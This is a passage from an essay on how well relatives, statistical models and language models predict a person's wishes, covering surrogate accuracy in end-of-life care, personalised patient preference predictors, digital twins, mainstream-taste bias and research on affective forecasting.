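A patient in a coma cannot correct a wrong guess about what they want, as Ruth can when a recommender system misjudges a film. Somebody else has to work out what the patient would choose, so medicine is a natural test of how well models and people can do this. Some patients have written an advance directive, a document that says which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Most have not, and the directives people do write often give no clear guidance, according to *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014). Doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have chosen.

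### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, found that surrogates correctly predict patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so the 16 studies in the review put hypothetical cases to people who could still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives an example in which the patient imagines having spent months in a coma after a stroke, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. Across the 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 scenarios.

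Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were even less accurate than relatives. *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent study of older couples, also concludes that planning ahead does not easily make partners more accurate.

Raw agreement can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, because on some questions nearly everyone gives the same answer. A separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict their answers.

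| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases out of 200, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met any of them could have said "yes" every time and been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians use a measure called kappa to allow for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so by chance alone they would agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases:

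(0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

On this question, the surrogates showed hardly any knowledge of the particular patient. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, patients were more evenly divided, and kappa was slightly below zero.

Relatives seem to misjudge what patients want partly because they can't fully set their own wishes aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that partners believed they should follow the other person's wishes, but some of their errors may have come from a different attitude to risk rather than from misunderstanding what the other person wanted.

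### A predictor for people like the patient, and one for the patient

If relatives are this unreliable, a statistical rule might match them. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't want it. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

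Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor would refine this rule with data on how preferences vary between groups. They proposed asking a representative sample 110 to 130 questions about their age, education, religion, health, mood, experience of illness, general goals for care, and the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. The survey would describe each treatment by how burdensome it is, what state it could leave the patient in, how likely that state is and how long it would last, since these matter more to most people than the name of the procedure. A statistical model would then link characteristics to preferences. For an unconscious 57-year-old woman with a college education and less than a 1% chance of recovering her ability to communicate, it would use similar people's answers to estimate what she would want. Rid and Wendler meant the predictor to inform,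 not replace, the family and doctors when the patient's wishes are unclear.

Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values rather than on those of other women her age. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) to fine-tune (further train) a language model on material specific to one person, such as emails, blog posts or earlier treatment decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what that person would choose. Other versions would learn from the person's answers to hypothetical treatment questions. Ruth's model would be trained on the eleven years of messages.

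### Results so far

The largest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about the individual's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. How much this accuracy reflects knowledge of individuals depends on how evenly the participants were split. If two-thirds wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

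In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions offering two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 53% when it saw five answers and 64% when it saw ten, and further examples helped much less.

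So GPT-4 could work out an answer it had not been given from similar choices. It is less clear whether it was learning about individuals. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by the same group, says that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike. If most patients put survival first, a few examples from any of them would reveal that.

The National University of Singapore, where Earp and several of his co-authors work, is developing a personalised predictor that applies someone's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, to new medical scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure alone doesn't show how much more accurate the prototype would be than guessing the most popular choice.

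### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor (Earp's "P4") fails whatever evidence the patient has left. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living like that on a machine. A model trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse life support. But her family could read the message themselves and see that it was recent, serious and addressed to someone she trusted. Fine-tuning loses all that context, so the predictor is unnecessary and a poor substitute for the message itself.

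If Alice never wrote anything relevant to the question, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her own style, but the answer will be based on patterns it learned from the population at large. Marchegiani calls this unhelpful and possibly misleading, because the family can't tell such a guess from a prediction based on real evidence.

She thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend in confidence that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared being judged. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce the view she stated most often, which is the one she had begun to doubt.

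Marchegiani would use AI to find evidence instead of predicting from it. Her Patient Preference Retriever would work roughly like this:

1. Split the patient's messages and documents into short passages, each with its date and source.
2. Convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. Turn the medical question into two statements, one for the treatment ("I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage") and one against.
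4. Find the passages whose vectors are closest to each statement.
5. Show them to the family and doctors word for word, with links to the originals.

For Alice, the search might find an email to her sister about never wanting to live attached to machines, and a message to her partner about not wanting to leave her children alone. The family would have to weigh the two. Marchegiani accepts that a search can miss relevant passages, and that showing private messages to relatives may expose things Alice wanted to hide from them.

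Marchegiani expects a predictor's answers to be accurate and to rest on the patient's own expressed values. Relying on those values matters a great deal for respecting Alice's autonomy, but only accuracy bears on whether a model knows what she would want, and neither half of the dilemma is decisive about accuracy. Population patterns can help with accuracy, since a rule that used no information about individual patients predicted their wishes as accurately as their relatives did. Marchegiani grants in a note that how accurate a predictor would be without direct evidence is an empirical question.

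Prediction is still necessary when the evidence is available, because somebody has to draw the right conclusion from it. Ruth's emails may not mention ventilators, but they may contain a long argument with her sister about how much treatment their mother should have. Marchegiani would count that as relevant evidence and let the family read it. Yet relatives who have discussed treatment with the patient predict no better than those who haven't, so a family could read every relevant email and still be wrong about what Ruth would want. A model that drew better conclusions from the same emails would therefore be useful.

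A predictor could also show its evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical predictor that points to an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. The family could look up the email and decide how much weight it deserves. Much of what Marchegiani says about lost context applies specifically to fine-tuning, and a model that read the retrieved passages with their dates and recipients would avoid that problem. She suggests testing a predictor against her retriever as well as against unaided relatives, which would show whether the model's inferences are worth having.

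### Different prompts, different patients

A model's answer about what Ruth would want shouldn't depend on who types the question or how. Sharadin (2024), in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, points out that language models often fail this requirement. Politeness, punctuation and choice of words can all change their output substantially. In one experiment he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. If a polite question yields "treat" and a blunt one "don't treat", someone other than the patient has to decide which answer to use. Prompts that work for one model may not work for another, and fine-tuning can change which ones work. Sharadin adds that developers could build a personalised predictor in many reasonable ways, and that these predictors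 would give different answers.

Earp and colleagues accept the problem but think testing can reduce it, for instance by combining the answers to many differently worded prompts. They also note that the wording of a question affects human surrogates' answers. This is a fair reply if the aim is to do better than relatives, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model knows what this patient wants, because an average over many prompts can be stable and still reflect the model's own biases.

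Those leanings differ between models. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) asked four language models to recommend treatment for a cancer patient and a heart patient, and to rate how aggressive each recommendation was from 1 to 5. With no information about the patient's values, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu added a statement of what the patient cared about, all four models acknowledged it every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. This was a pilot with two cases and one run of each prompt, and it asked for recommendations rather than predictions of what the patient would want. Still, it suggests that when Alice has left no evidence of her wishes, the answer her family gets may depend on which model the hospital uses.

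### The patient's answer as the criterion

All these tests compare models with relatives or with chance, and all count the patient's own answer as correct. As with the personality questionnaires, even a perfect model could therefore only match the patient. That standard makes sense for choosing a surrogate, whose job is to stand in for someone who can't speak. But even a very large study of this kind could show only that a model predicts a patient's preferences better than the family does.

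The patient's answer may be a poor guide. People usually have never been in the condition they are asked to imagine, and healthy people often misjudge what life with a disability is like. The answer is also difficult to check later because, as Earp and colleagues note, a patient who dies can't confirm the decision, and one who recovers may have changed so much through the illness that their approval doesn't show what they would have said before. They suggest studying people who are close to losing the capacity to decide, and comparing predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

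Earp and colleagues also say that their predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper preferences and values, which is close to what the patient would want on reflection, rather than the treatment the patient would actually choose. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles kept them from agreeing to medication through a drip. If that person wanted above all to live, a recommendation to use the drip would fit their values better than their refusal did, but it would count as an error in a test based on their stated choice.

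## What does a model miss about an unusual person?

When patients have left no evidence of their wishes, a model can only go by what other people want. That can work about as well as asking a relative, but it should work worst for people whose values or histories few others share, because patterns learned from many people reveal less about someone unlike them. This is the argument from idiosyncrasy. Mill complained that society misapplies general presumptions to individual cases, and by this argument a model does the same with more specific presumptions.

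Suppose Ruth enjoys payroll itself, and balancing four hundred timesheets to the penny each month makes her happier than praise, money or a good cause would. The charity has nine employees, and paying them takes an hour. A model that goes by what most people want from work would probably count the charity's mission in favour of the move and overlook the payroll work she would lose.

### Low average error

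A model can look accurate while knowing nothing about people like Ruth. Imagine that 100 office workers say how much they would miss the routine parts of their job, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (terribly). Eighty answer 4, ten answer 1 and ten answer 7. Model A predicts 4 for everybody. It is exactly right about eighty people and three points out for the other twenty, so its average error is 0.6. Researchers often turn this into an accuracy score by dividing the error by the range of the scale, here 6, and subtracting the result from 1:

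1 − (0.6 ÷ 6) = 0.90

Model B is exactly right for all twenty unusual people but off by one point for each of the other eighty. Its average error is 0.8 and its accuracy is about 0.87. Model A scores better, even though it makes the same prediction for everyone.

Guessing near the average is also sensible when the evidence about someone is weak. A standard formula for the best guess is:

average + reliability × (what the evidence suggests − average)

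If the average is 4, Ruth's emails suggest 7 and the reliability of that evidence is 0.3, the best guess is 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.9. This keeps the average error small for people whose emails look like hers, but if Ruth is a 7, the guess is 2.1 points too low. With a reliability of 0.9, the guess would be 6.7. So the argument from idiosyncrasy gets much weaker as a model's evidence about a person improves.

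*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's average error can hide large errors for unusual people. GPT-4 and three smaller models read 125 people's Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire for each person. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The typical user scored 4.25, so a model could do well on average by assuming that everyone was very open. Two of the smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. These are old models and the sample is small, but average error can mislead researchers in the same way about any model.

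### Twins that resemble everyone else

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

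| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures how well the twins rank people on a given question. It can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built only from their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from more data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. Even so, 0.197 is a weak correlation for a model given 500 answers.

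Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers:

1. Insufficient individuation: the answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
2. Stereotyping: they were closer still to the answers of twins that had only demographic facts.
3. Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
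4. Ideological bias: twins gave answers more favourable to other people and to technology, for instance accepting hiring by algorithm more readily.
5. Hyper-rationality: they knew facts that people didn't, and more often gave the answer that good reasoning would favour.

A twin of Ruth would therefore tend to be more typical and more sensible than she is. A more sensible twin isn't necessarily a better guide to what Ruth would want on reflection, because that reflection would have to start from her own values, and a model that has missed the timesheets would start from somebody else's.

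*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) investigated what the twins were missing by separating each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in these departures was stable. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro, rather than a tendency to answer high or low on everything. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model.

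This extends the argument beyond a few eccentrics. Someone can be ordinary in most ways and still differ from the average on the one question that matters to a decision, as Ruth does about timesheets. It also makes Park and colleagues' result more impressive, since their twins, which used a newer model and a two-hour interview, did clearly beat guessing the most popular answer.

### Users with unusual tastes

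Recommender systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure how closely each user's tastes match other users'. In *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, Analytis and Hager (2023) tested five kinds of collaborative filtering on ratings of films, jokes and faces. They scored each by how often it correctly predicted which of two items a user would prefer, so guessing would score 50%. On films, one method scored 61% for the average user, 82% for the 1% of users it predicted best and 43% for the 1% it predicted worst.

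Chance will put some users at the bottom of any such ranking. But for jokes and faces, two factors together explained roughly 64–86% of the differences in accuracy between users: how mainstream a user's tastes were, and how much their similarity to other users varied. All of these users had rated every item, so the software had as many ratings from those with unusual tastes as from everyone else.

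In a simulation from *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017), the average rating is a good guide for people with mainstream tastes, but usually not for people with unusual tastes, who need to find the few others who share them. Finding those people takes many ratings in common, because two people can easily agree about three films by chance. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from this search, but until they have rated many items, even they usually do better by relying on the average.

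*Who predicts better?* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008), cited in *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020), reported that strangers can predict better than a recommender system for users with atypical profiles. This is compatible with software beating friends and family at predicting which jokes people would like, because the software won on average. Perhaps a stranger can look at an odd list of favourites and guess what connects them, whereas collaborative filtering needs another user with a similar list. A language model might be able to make the same kind of guess, but the 2008 experiment is too old to show whether it would.

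### When personal data helps

Some studies have got much more out of personal data. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The models, called digital twins, received a profile of each smoker and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three. The best twins matched the exact rating on a five-point scale 49% of the time for message quality, 45% for help with cravings and 49% for help with quitting. On average, twins were about 12 percentage points more accurate than language models without the smoker's past ratings. The twins were not compared with a method that simply repeated each smoker's usual rating, so part of the gain may have come from learning that some people rate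 everything highly.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the argument from idiosyncrasy. The researchers built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. In the best case, the correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.30 with basic demographics to 0.59 with more than 700 recorded answers. With one of the models, accuracy improved by 8.6 percentage points on the questions it had most often got wrong without personal data, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest ones. The extra data helped most where the most common answer was wrong for the person, which is where a model should be weakest according to the argument.

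The German twins probably did so much better than Peng and colleagues' twins because their test questions were picked at random from the same survey as the recorded answers. Someone's answers about rent and savings reveal a lot about their housing and income. Similarly, in Ahn and colleagues' data, the language model recovered far more about people's support for policies than about anything else. A model with eleven years of Ruth's messages may therefore predict her unusual views on subjects she often writes about, but predict the average person's views on other subjects.

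### Three gaps

A model may miss something about Ruth because nobody recorded it, because it was recorded but few people in the training data are like her, or because she can't put it into words. These gaps need different remedies.

Ruth may never have written about the timesheets, since none of her friends would be interested. A model that lacks such a fact tends to guess. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve language models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged that 35–49% of each model's claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions. More data about other people would only make such guesses more plausible. Longer memory helps once Ruth mentions the timesheets, but it can also preserve wrong guesses. In a small pilot with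 two invented users, the models that added new guesses fastest almost never removed an old one. The real remedy is to ask better questions. Asking Ruth what she would miss about her job might bring out the timesheets in a minute.

Now suppose she did once tell her sister how much she loves a month that balances. The model has the message, but most people in its training data who said such things were joking. A longer memory won't help, because the model already has the message, but more data from people like Ruth will. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score possible replies by how much a user would like them. With standard training, the models picked the preferred reply 88% of the time for users with common preferences and 57% of the time for those with rare ones. On a second dataset the figures were 79% and 31%, the latter worse than chance. Extra training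 on the rare groups raised the two low figures to about 75%, without making the models noticeably worse for the majority.

That method needs enough people with the same rare preference, and Ruth may be the only person with hers. Better use of her own record could still help. Ahn and colleagues compared a language model with a simple regression that used the same records and was trained on other participants' answers to the same question. The regression explained two to three times as much of how people differed from the average.

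The hardest thing for a model to learn about an unusual person is what an experience is like for them. Ruth can say that a balanced month is "satisfying", but people also use that word for a tidy drawer, and a model will probably take it in the usual sense. If the words are the problem, a longer memory or more text won't fix it. It might help to ask her for comparisons, such as what she would give up to keep the feeling. Records of her behaviour could also show the feeling's effects, for instance that she has twice turned down promotion to a job with no payroll in it. A model might predict her choices quite well from such evidence, but it would be less able to judge how much the feeling is worth to her, especially compared with a life she hasn't tried.

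### Telling the model

Ruth can tell the model what is unusual about her. That closes the first gap for whatever she thinks to mention, but she may not realise that other people don't feel as she does about timesheets. The model could ask her, if it can tell which of its beliefs about her are guesses. In Sun and colleagues' study, models were poor to fairly good at identifying their own unsupported claims. Across the twelve models, those that admitted to the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though the pattern is uncertain with so few models.

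A model can also give too much weight to what a person says. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' suggestions included 83–87% of the useful items without a user profile, but only 34–47% with one. If Ruth says she loves payroll, such a model might suggest only payroll jobs and leave out others she would like for different reasons.

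Disclosure works best when what the person says bears directly on the question, but that leaves less for the model to work out. If Ruth tells it that she would be miserable without the timesheets and it predicts that she would be miserable, it is only repeating her opinion. The model could still add something by combining what she says with facts she doesn't know, such as how long the charity's payroll takes, but it would depend on her account of what makes her unusual.

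She might think the timesheets make her content when it is really the colleagues she has lunch with every day. A model that believed her would make the same mistake. To do better, it would need independent evidence, such as messages showing that her good months were the ones when those colleagues were in the office, whether or not the figures balanced.

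## How well do people predict their own feelings?

Even if a model detected that Ruth was wrong about what makes her content at work, it would still have to predict her future feelings better than she can. Psychologists call predicting how one will feel after a future event affective forecasting. In their review *Affective Forecasting*, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. Ruth might correctly predict that she would be sad to leave the building firm, but expect the sadness to last until June even though it would be gone by March.

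### Overestimating the impact

People often expect an event to affect them more strongly and for longer than it does. Wilson and Gilbert call this the impact bias. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy holidays.

One cause of error is focalism, which means concentrating on the main feature of a future event and forgetting what else will be going on. Someone looking forward to a beach holiday pictures the sunset, but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Wilson's team found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, apparently because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The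 error shrank when fans first considered how they would spend the following days, in classes, at meals and with friends.

People also underestimate how well they will adapt, an error that *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* calls immune neglect. This error seems at least partly correctable. In research on health conditions cited by Walsh and Ayton (2009), exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias.

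Both mistakes would lead Ruth to overestimate how much her decision will affect her feelings. She probably thinks of the charity's mission but overlooks the broken printer, and thinks of the colleagues she would miss but overlooks the ones she would meet. A model could tell her, without reading any of her emails, that the difference will probably be smaller than she expects.

### What the question means

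Levine and colleagues argue that some of the bias comes from how psychologists measure it. In most studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researchers want to know how they will feel about the result. A week later, with no mention of the election, the same person answers about life as a whole.

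To test this, Levine and colleagues recruited 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half were asked about their happiness in general and half about their happiness with the result. McCain's supporters predicted about 3 for either question, and Obama's supporters about 7.5.

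After Obama won, the wording of the question made a large difference. Students who reported their happiness in general had exaggerated how the result would affect them, McCain's supporters most of all. Among students asked how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than expected. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

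Clarifying the question also made predictions less extreme. Some students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after an exam result. Others first predicted how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, then answered the same question about general happiness. The second group's average prediction was 7.4 instead of 8.4 for an unexpectedly good grade, and 5.1 instead of 4.3 for a disappointing one.

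Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected mainly to a meta-analysis that Levine and colleagues had published alongside the experiments, saying that it left out many contrary studies, miscoded others and pooled conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Coding made a large difference for studies that asked about the event itself straight after it happened. Levine and colleagues had found no overestimation on average in these studies, but Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation gave an average overestimation of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

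The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "straight after". Levine, Lench and colleagues ran an experiment on this in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). Some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, close enough to the predictions that the difference could be due to chance. Those who first answered questions on matters such as the quality of the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

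People can predict fairly well how bad something will feel while they are thinking about it, but can be poor at predicting how soon they will be thinking about something else. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their general mood, but say the usual method makes the error look bigger than it is.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to Ruth. Students have much besides an election result to think about during the week, whereas a job fills most of the day. Focalism may therefore distort her forecast less than it did the students', but she could still underestimate how quickly she would get used to the charity's mission or the smaller salary.

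### Errors of level and errors of rank

A biased forecast can still be informative. Suppose Ruth predicts that her happiness will be 8 out of 10 at the charity and 5 if she stays, and the true figures would be 6 and 4. She has overestimated both but ranked the two jobs correctly. Her forecast is good enough to tell her where she would be happier, but it could mislead her about whether the gain is worth a third of her pay, because she expects a gain of three points and would get two.

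Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 forecasting studies. They checked whether people who predicted stronger feelings than others went on to have them, as well as how close the predictions were to the feelings themselves. The Association for Psychological Science calls their conclusion less damning than the usual one, but the correlation is still modest. Levine and colleagues cite an average of 0.28 between predicted and experienced emotion from Mathieu and Gosling's work. In their own election study, the correlation was 0.30 for happiness in general and 0.89 for happiness about the result. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it pools both candidates' supporters, and anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have predicted much of the difference in happiness.

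The best evidence on everyday feelings comes from *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026). For a week, 209 adults in Australia received nine short surveys a day on their phones at random moments, a method called experience sampling. In each survey, they rated current feelings such as peacefulness, excitement, sadness and anxiety from 0 to 100. Each evening, they predicted the next day's feelings and rated the day just ending from memory. They also predicted their feelings for the whole week at the start and rated the week at the end.

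| Average rating (0–100) | Forecast | At the time | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings, one day | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Unpleasant feelings, one day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Pleasant feelings, one week | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Unpleasant feelings, one week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

People expected a much worse week than they had, predicting unpleasant feelings 16 points higher than those they reported at the time. Their other errors about the level of their feelings were much smaller.

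Participants knew how cheerful they generally were, but not much about which days would be more cheerful than usual. Someone who typically forecast feelings 10 points more pleasant than another person did went on to report feelings about 8 points more pleasant. But when people forecast that tomorrow would be 10 points more pleasant than their own usual day, it was only about 2.6 points more pleasant. Ruth's decision depends on this harder kind of prediction, because she needs to know how she herself would feel in one job compared with the other.

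People did better when they had a particular event in mind. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 people each morning named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel, then reported in the evening how they had felt. When they expected an event to feel worse than their usual dreaded event, it felt worse by about half as much as they had predicted. They overestimated how bad they would feel by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

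Errors of level are easy to correct. A model given only Ruth's forecast for next week could subtract 16 points from the unpleasant feelings she expects and, on average, come closer to the truth than she did. In a limited sense it would know her feelings better than she does, though she could do the subtraction herself. To correct her ranking of the two jobs, it would need information about her or the jobs.

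### Feelings at the time and feelings in memory

The table also shows that the accuracy of a forecast depends on when people report the feeling. Forecasts of a day's unpleasant feelings matched what people remembered that evening almost exactly, but were about six points higher than what they had reported during the day. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections agree because people draw on memory for both. They cite a study of holidays in which people's predictions and memories were both more emotional than their ratings during the trip.

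The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues showed how much people's memory of an experience can differ from the experience itself. In one trial of their best-known experiment, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed very slightly. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet most volunteers chose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman explained this by the peak-end rule: people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

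The wording of the question may again explain part of this. Levine and colleagues cite Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein's argument that people asked to rate a past experience think they are being asked how pleasant it was on average, in which case it is reasonable to ignore its length. That can't fully explain the cold water result, because those volunteers were choosing what to go through next.

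If Ruth spends a dull year at the charity that ends with a triumphant fundraising dinner, she may remember it as a good year. Whether a model's forecast beat hers would depend on whether they were judged against how she felt during the year or how she remembered it. Most of what a language model has read about jobs was written by people looking back on them, so it might be better at predicting the memory. Ruth's archive would give it some evidence of how she felt at the time, such as a message sent from her desk complaining that she is bored.

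Experience sampling avoids most errors of memory, but it misses some moments. Moeck and colleagues' participants answered 71% of the surveys, and people who are quarrelling or rushing to meet a deadline are presumably less likely to respond. The method also relies on people's reports of how they feel at that moment, which can be wrong too.

### One stranger's report

If Ruth's imagination is unreliable, she could ask someone who has already made the same move. Gilbert and colleagues tested how well this works in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes their two experiments.

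Thirty-three female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men and predicted beforehand how much they would enjoy it. Some made the prediction from the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time gave details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only a number from 1 to 100 showing how much another woman had enjoyed her date with the same man. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. (The paper counts only 25 forecasts, presumably because the first woman to meet each man supplied the number.)

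Predictions from the stranger's rating had about half the error of predictions from the photograph and profile. Yet three-quarters of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given them the more accurate forecast, and 84% thought the same about a future date.

In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story after being told it would be used to assign them to one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others made their prediction knowing only how one other student had felt about being assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned everyone to that type. Predictions based on the other student's reaction had 63% less error than those based on the descriptions. A separate group of students who heard about the experiment also expected the descriptions to be more useful than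 the other student's reaction.

Gilbert's explanation is that people's reactions are much more alike than they suppose. Nearly everyone prefers being warm to being cold and having friends to having enemies. A report also comes from someone who went through the event, including the dull and awkward parts that people leave out when they imagine it.

A model could use this method on a far larger scale. Collaborative filtering already does so with ratings, and a language model has been trained on accounts by many people who left a company for a charity. If one stranger's rating can predict a person's feelings better than her own imagination does, a hundred reports from payroll managers who made Ruth's move might predict hers better still. The model could keep its advantage even after showing her the reports, because if she is like the women in the experiment, she would still trust her imagination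 over them.

The experiments show less about a decision like Ruth's than this suggests. The women had only a photograph and a few facts about a stranger, while Ruth has had eleven years to learn what a working week does to her. The other woman had also met the same man and rated the date itself, but the reports in a model's training data mostly describe other charities and come from people with some reason to write about them, often long afterwards. All the women saw the other woman's rating before their date, so a high one may have put them in the mood to enjoy it and made the report look more accurate than it was.

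Reports from other people also miss what is particular to one person, such as Ruth's love of timesheets. In Joel and colleagues' speed-dating study, the largest part of attraction was specific to the pair, which another woman's rating doesn't measure. Her rating may have been the better predictor only because a photograph and a profile are even less informative.

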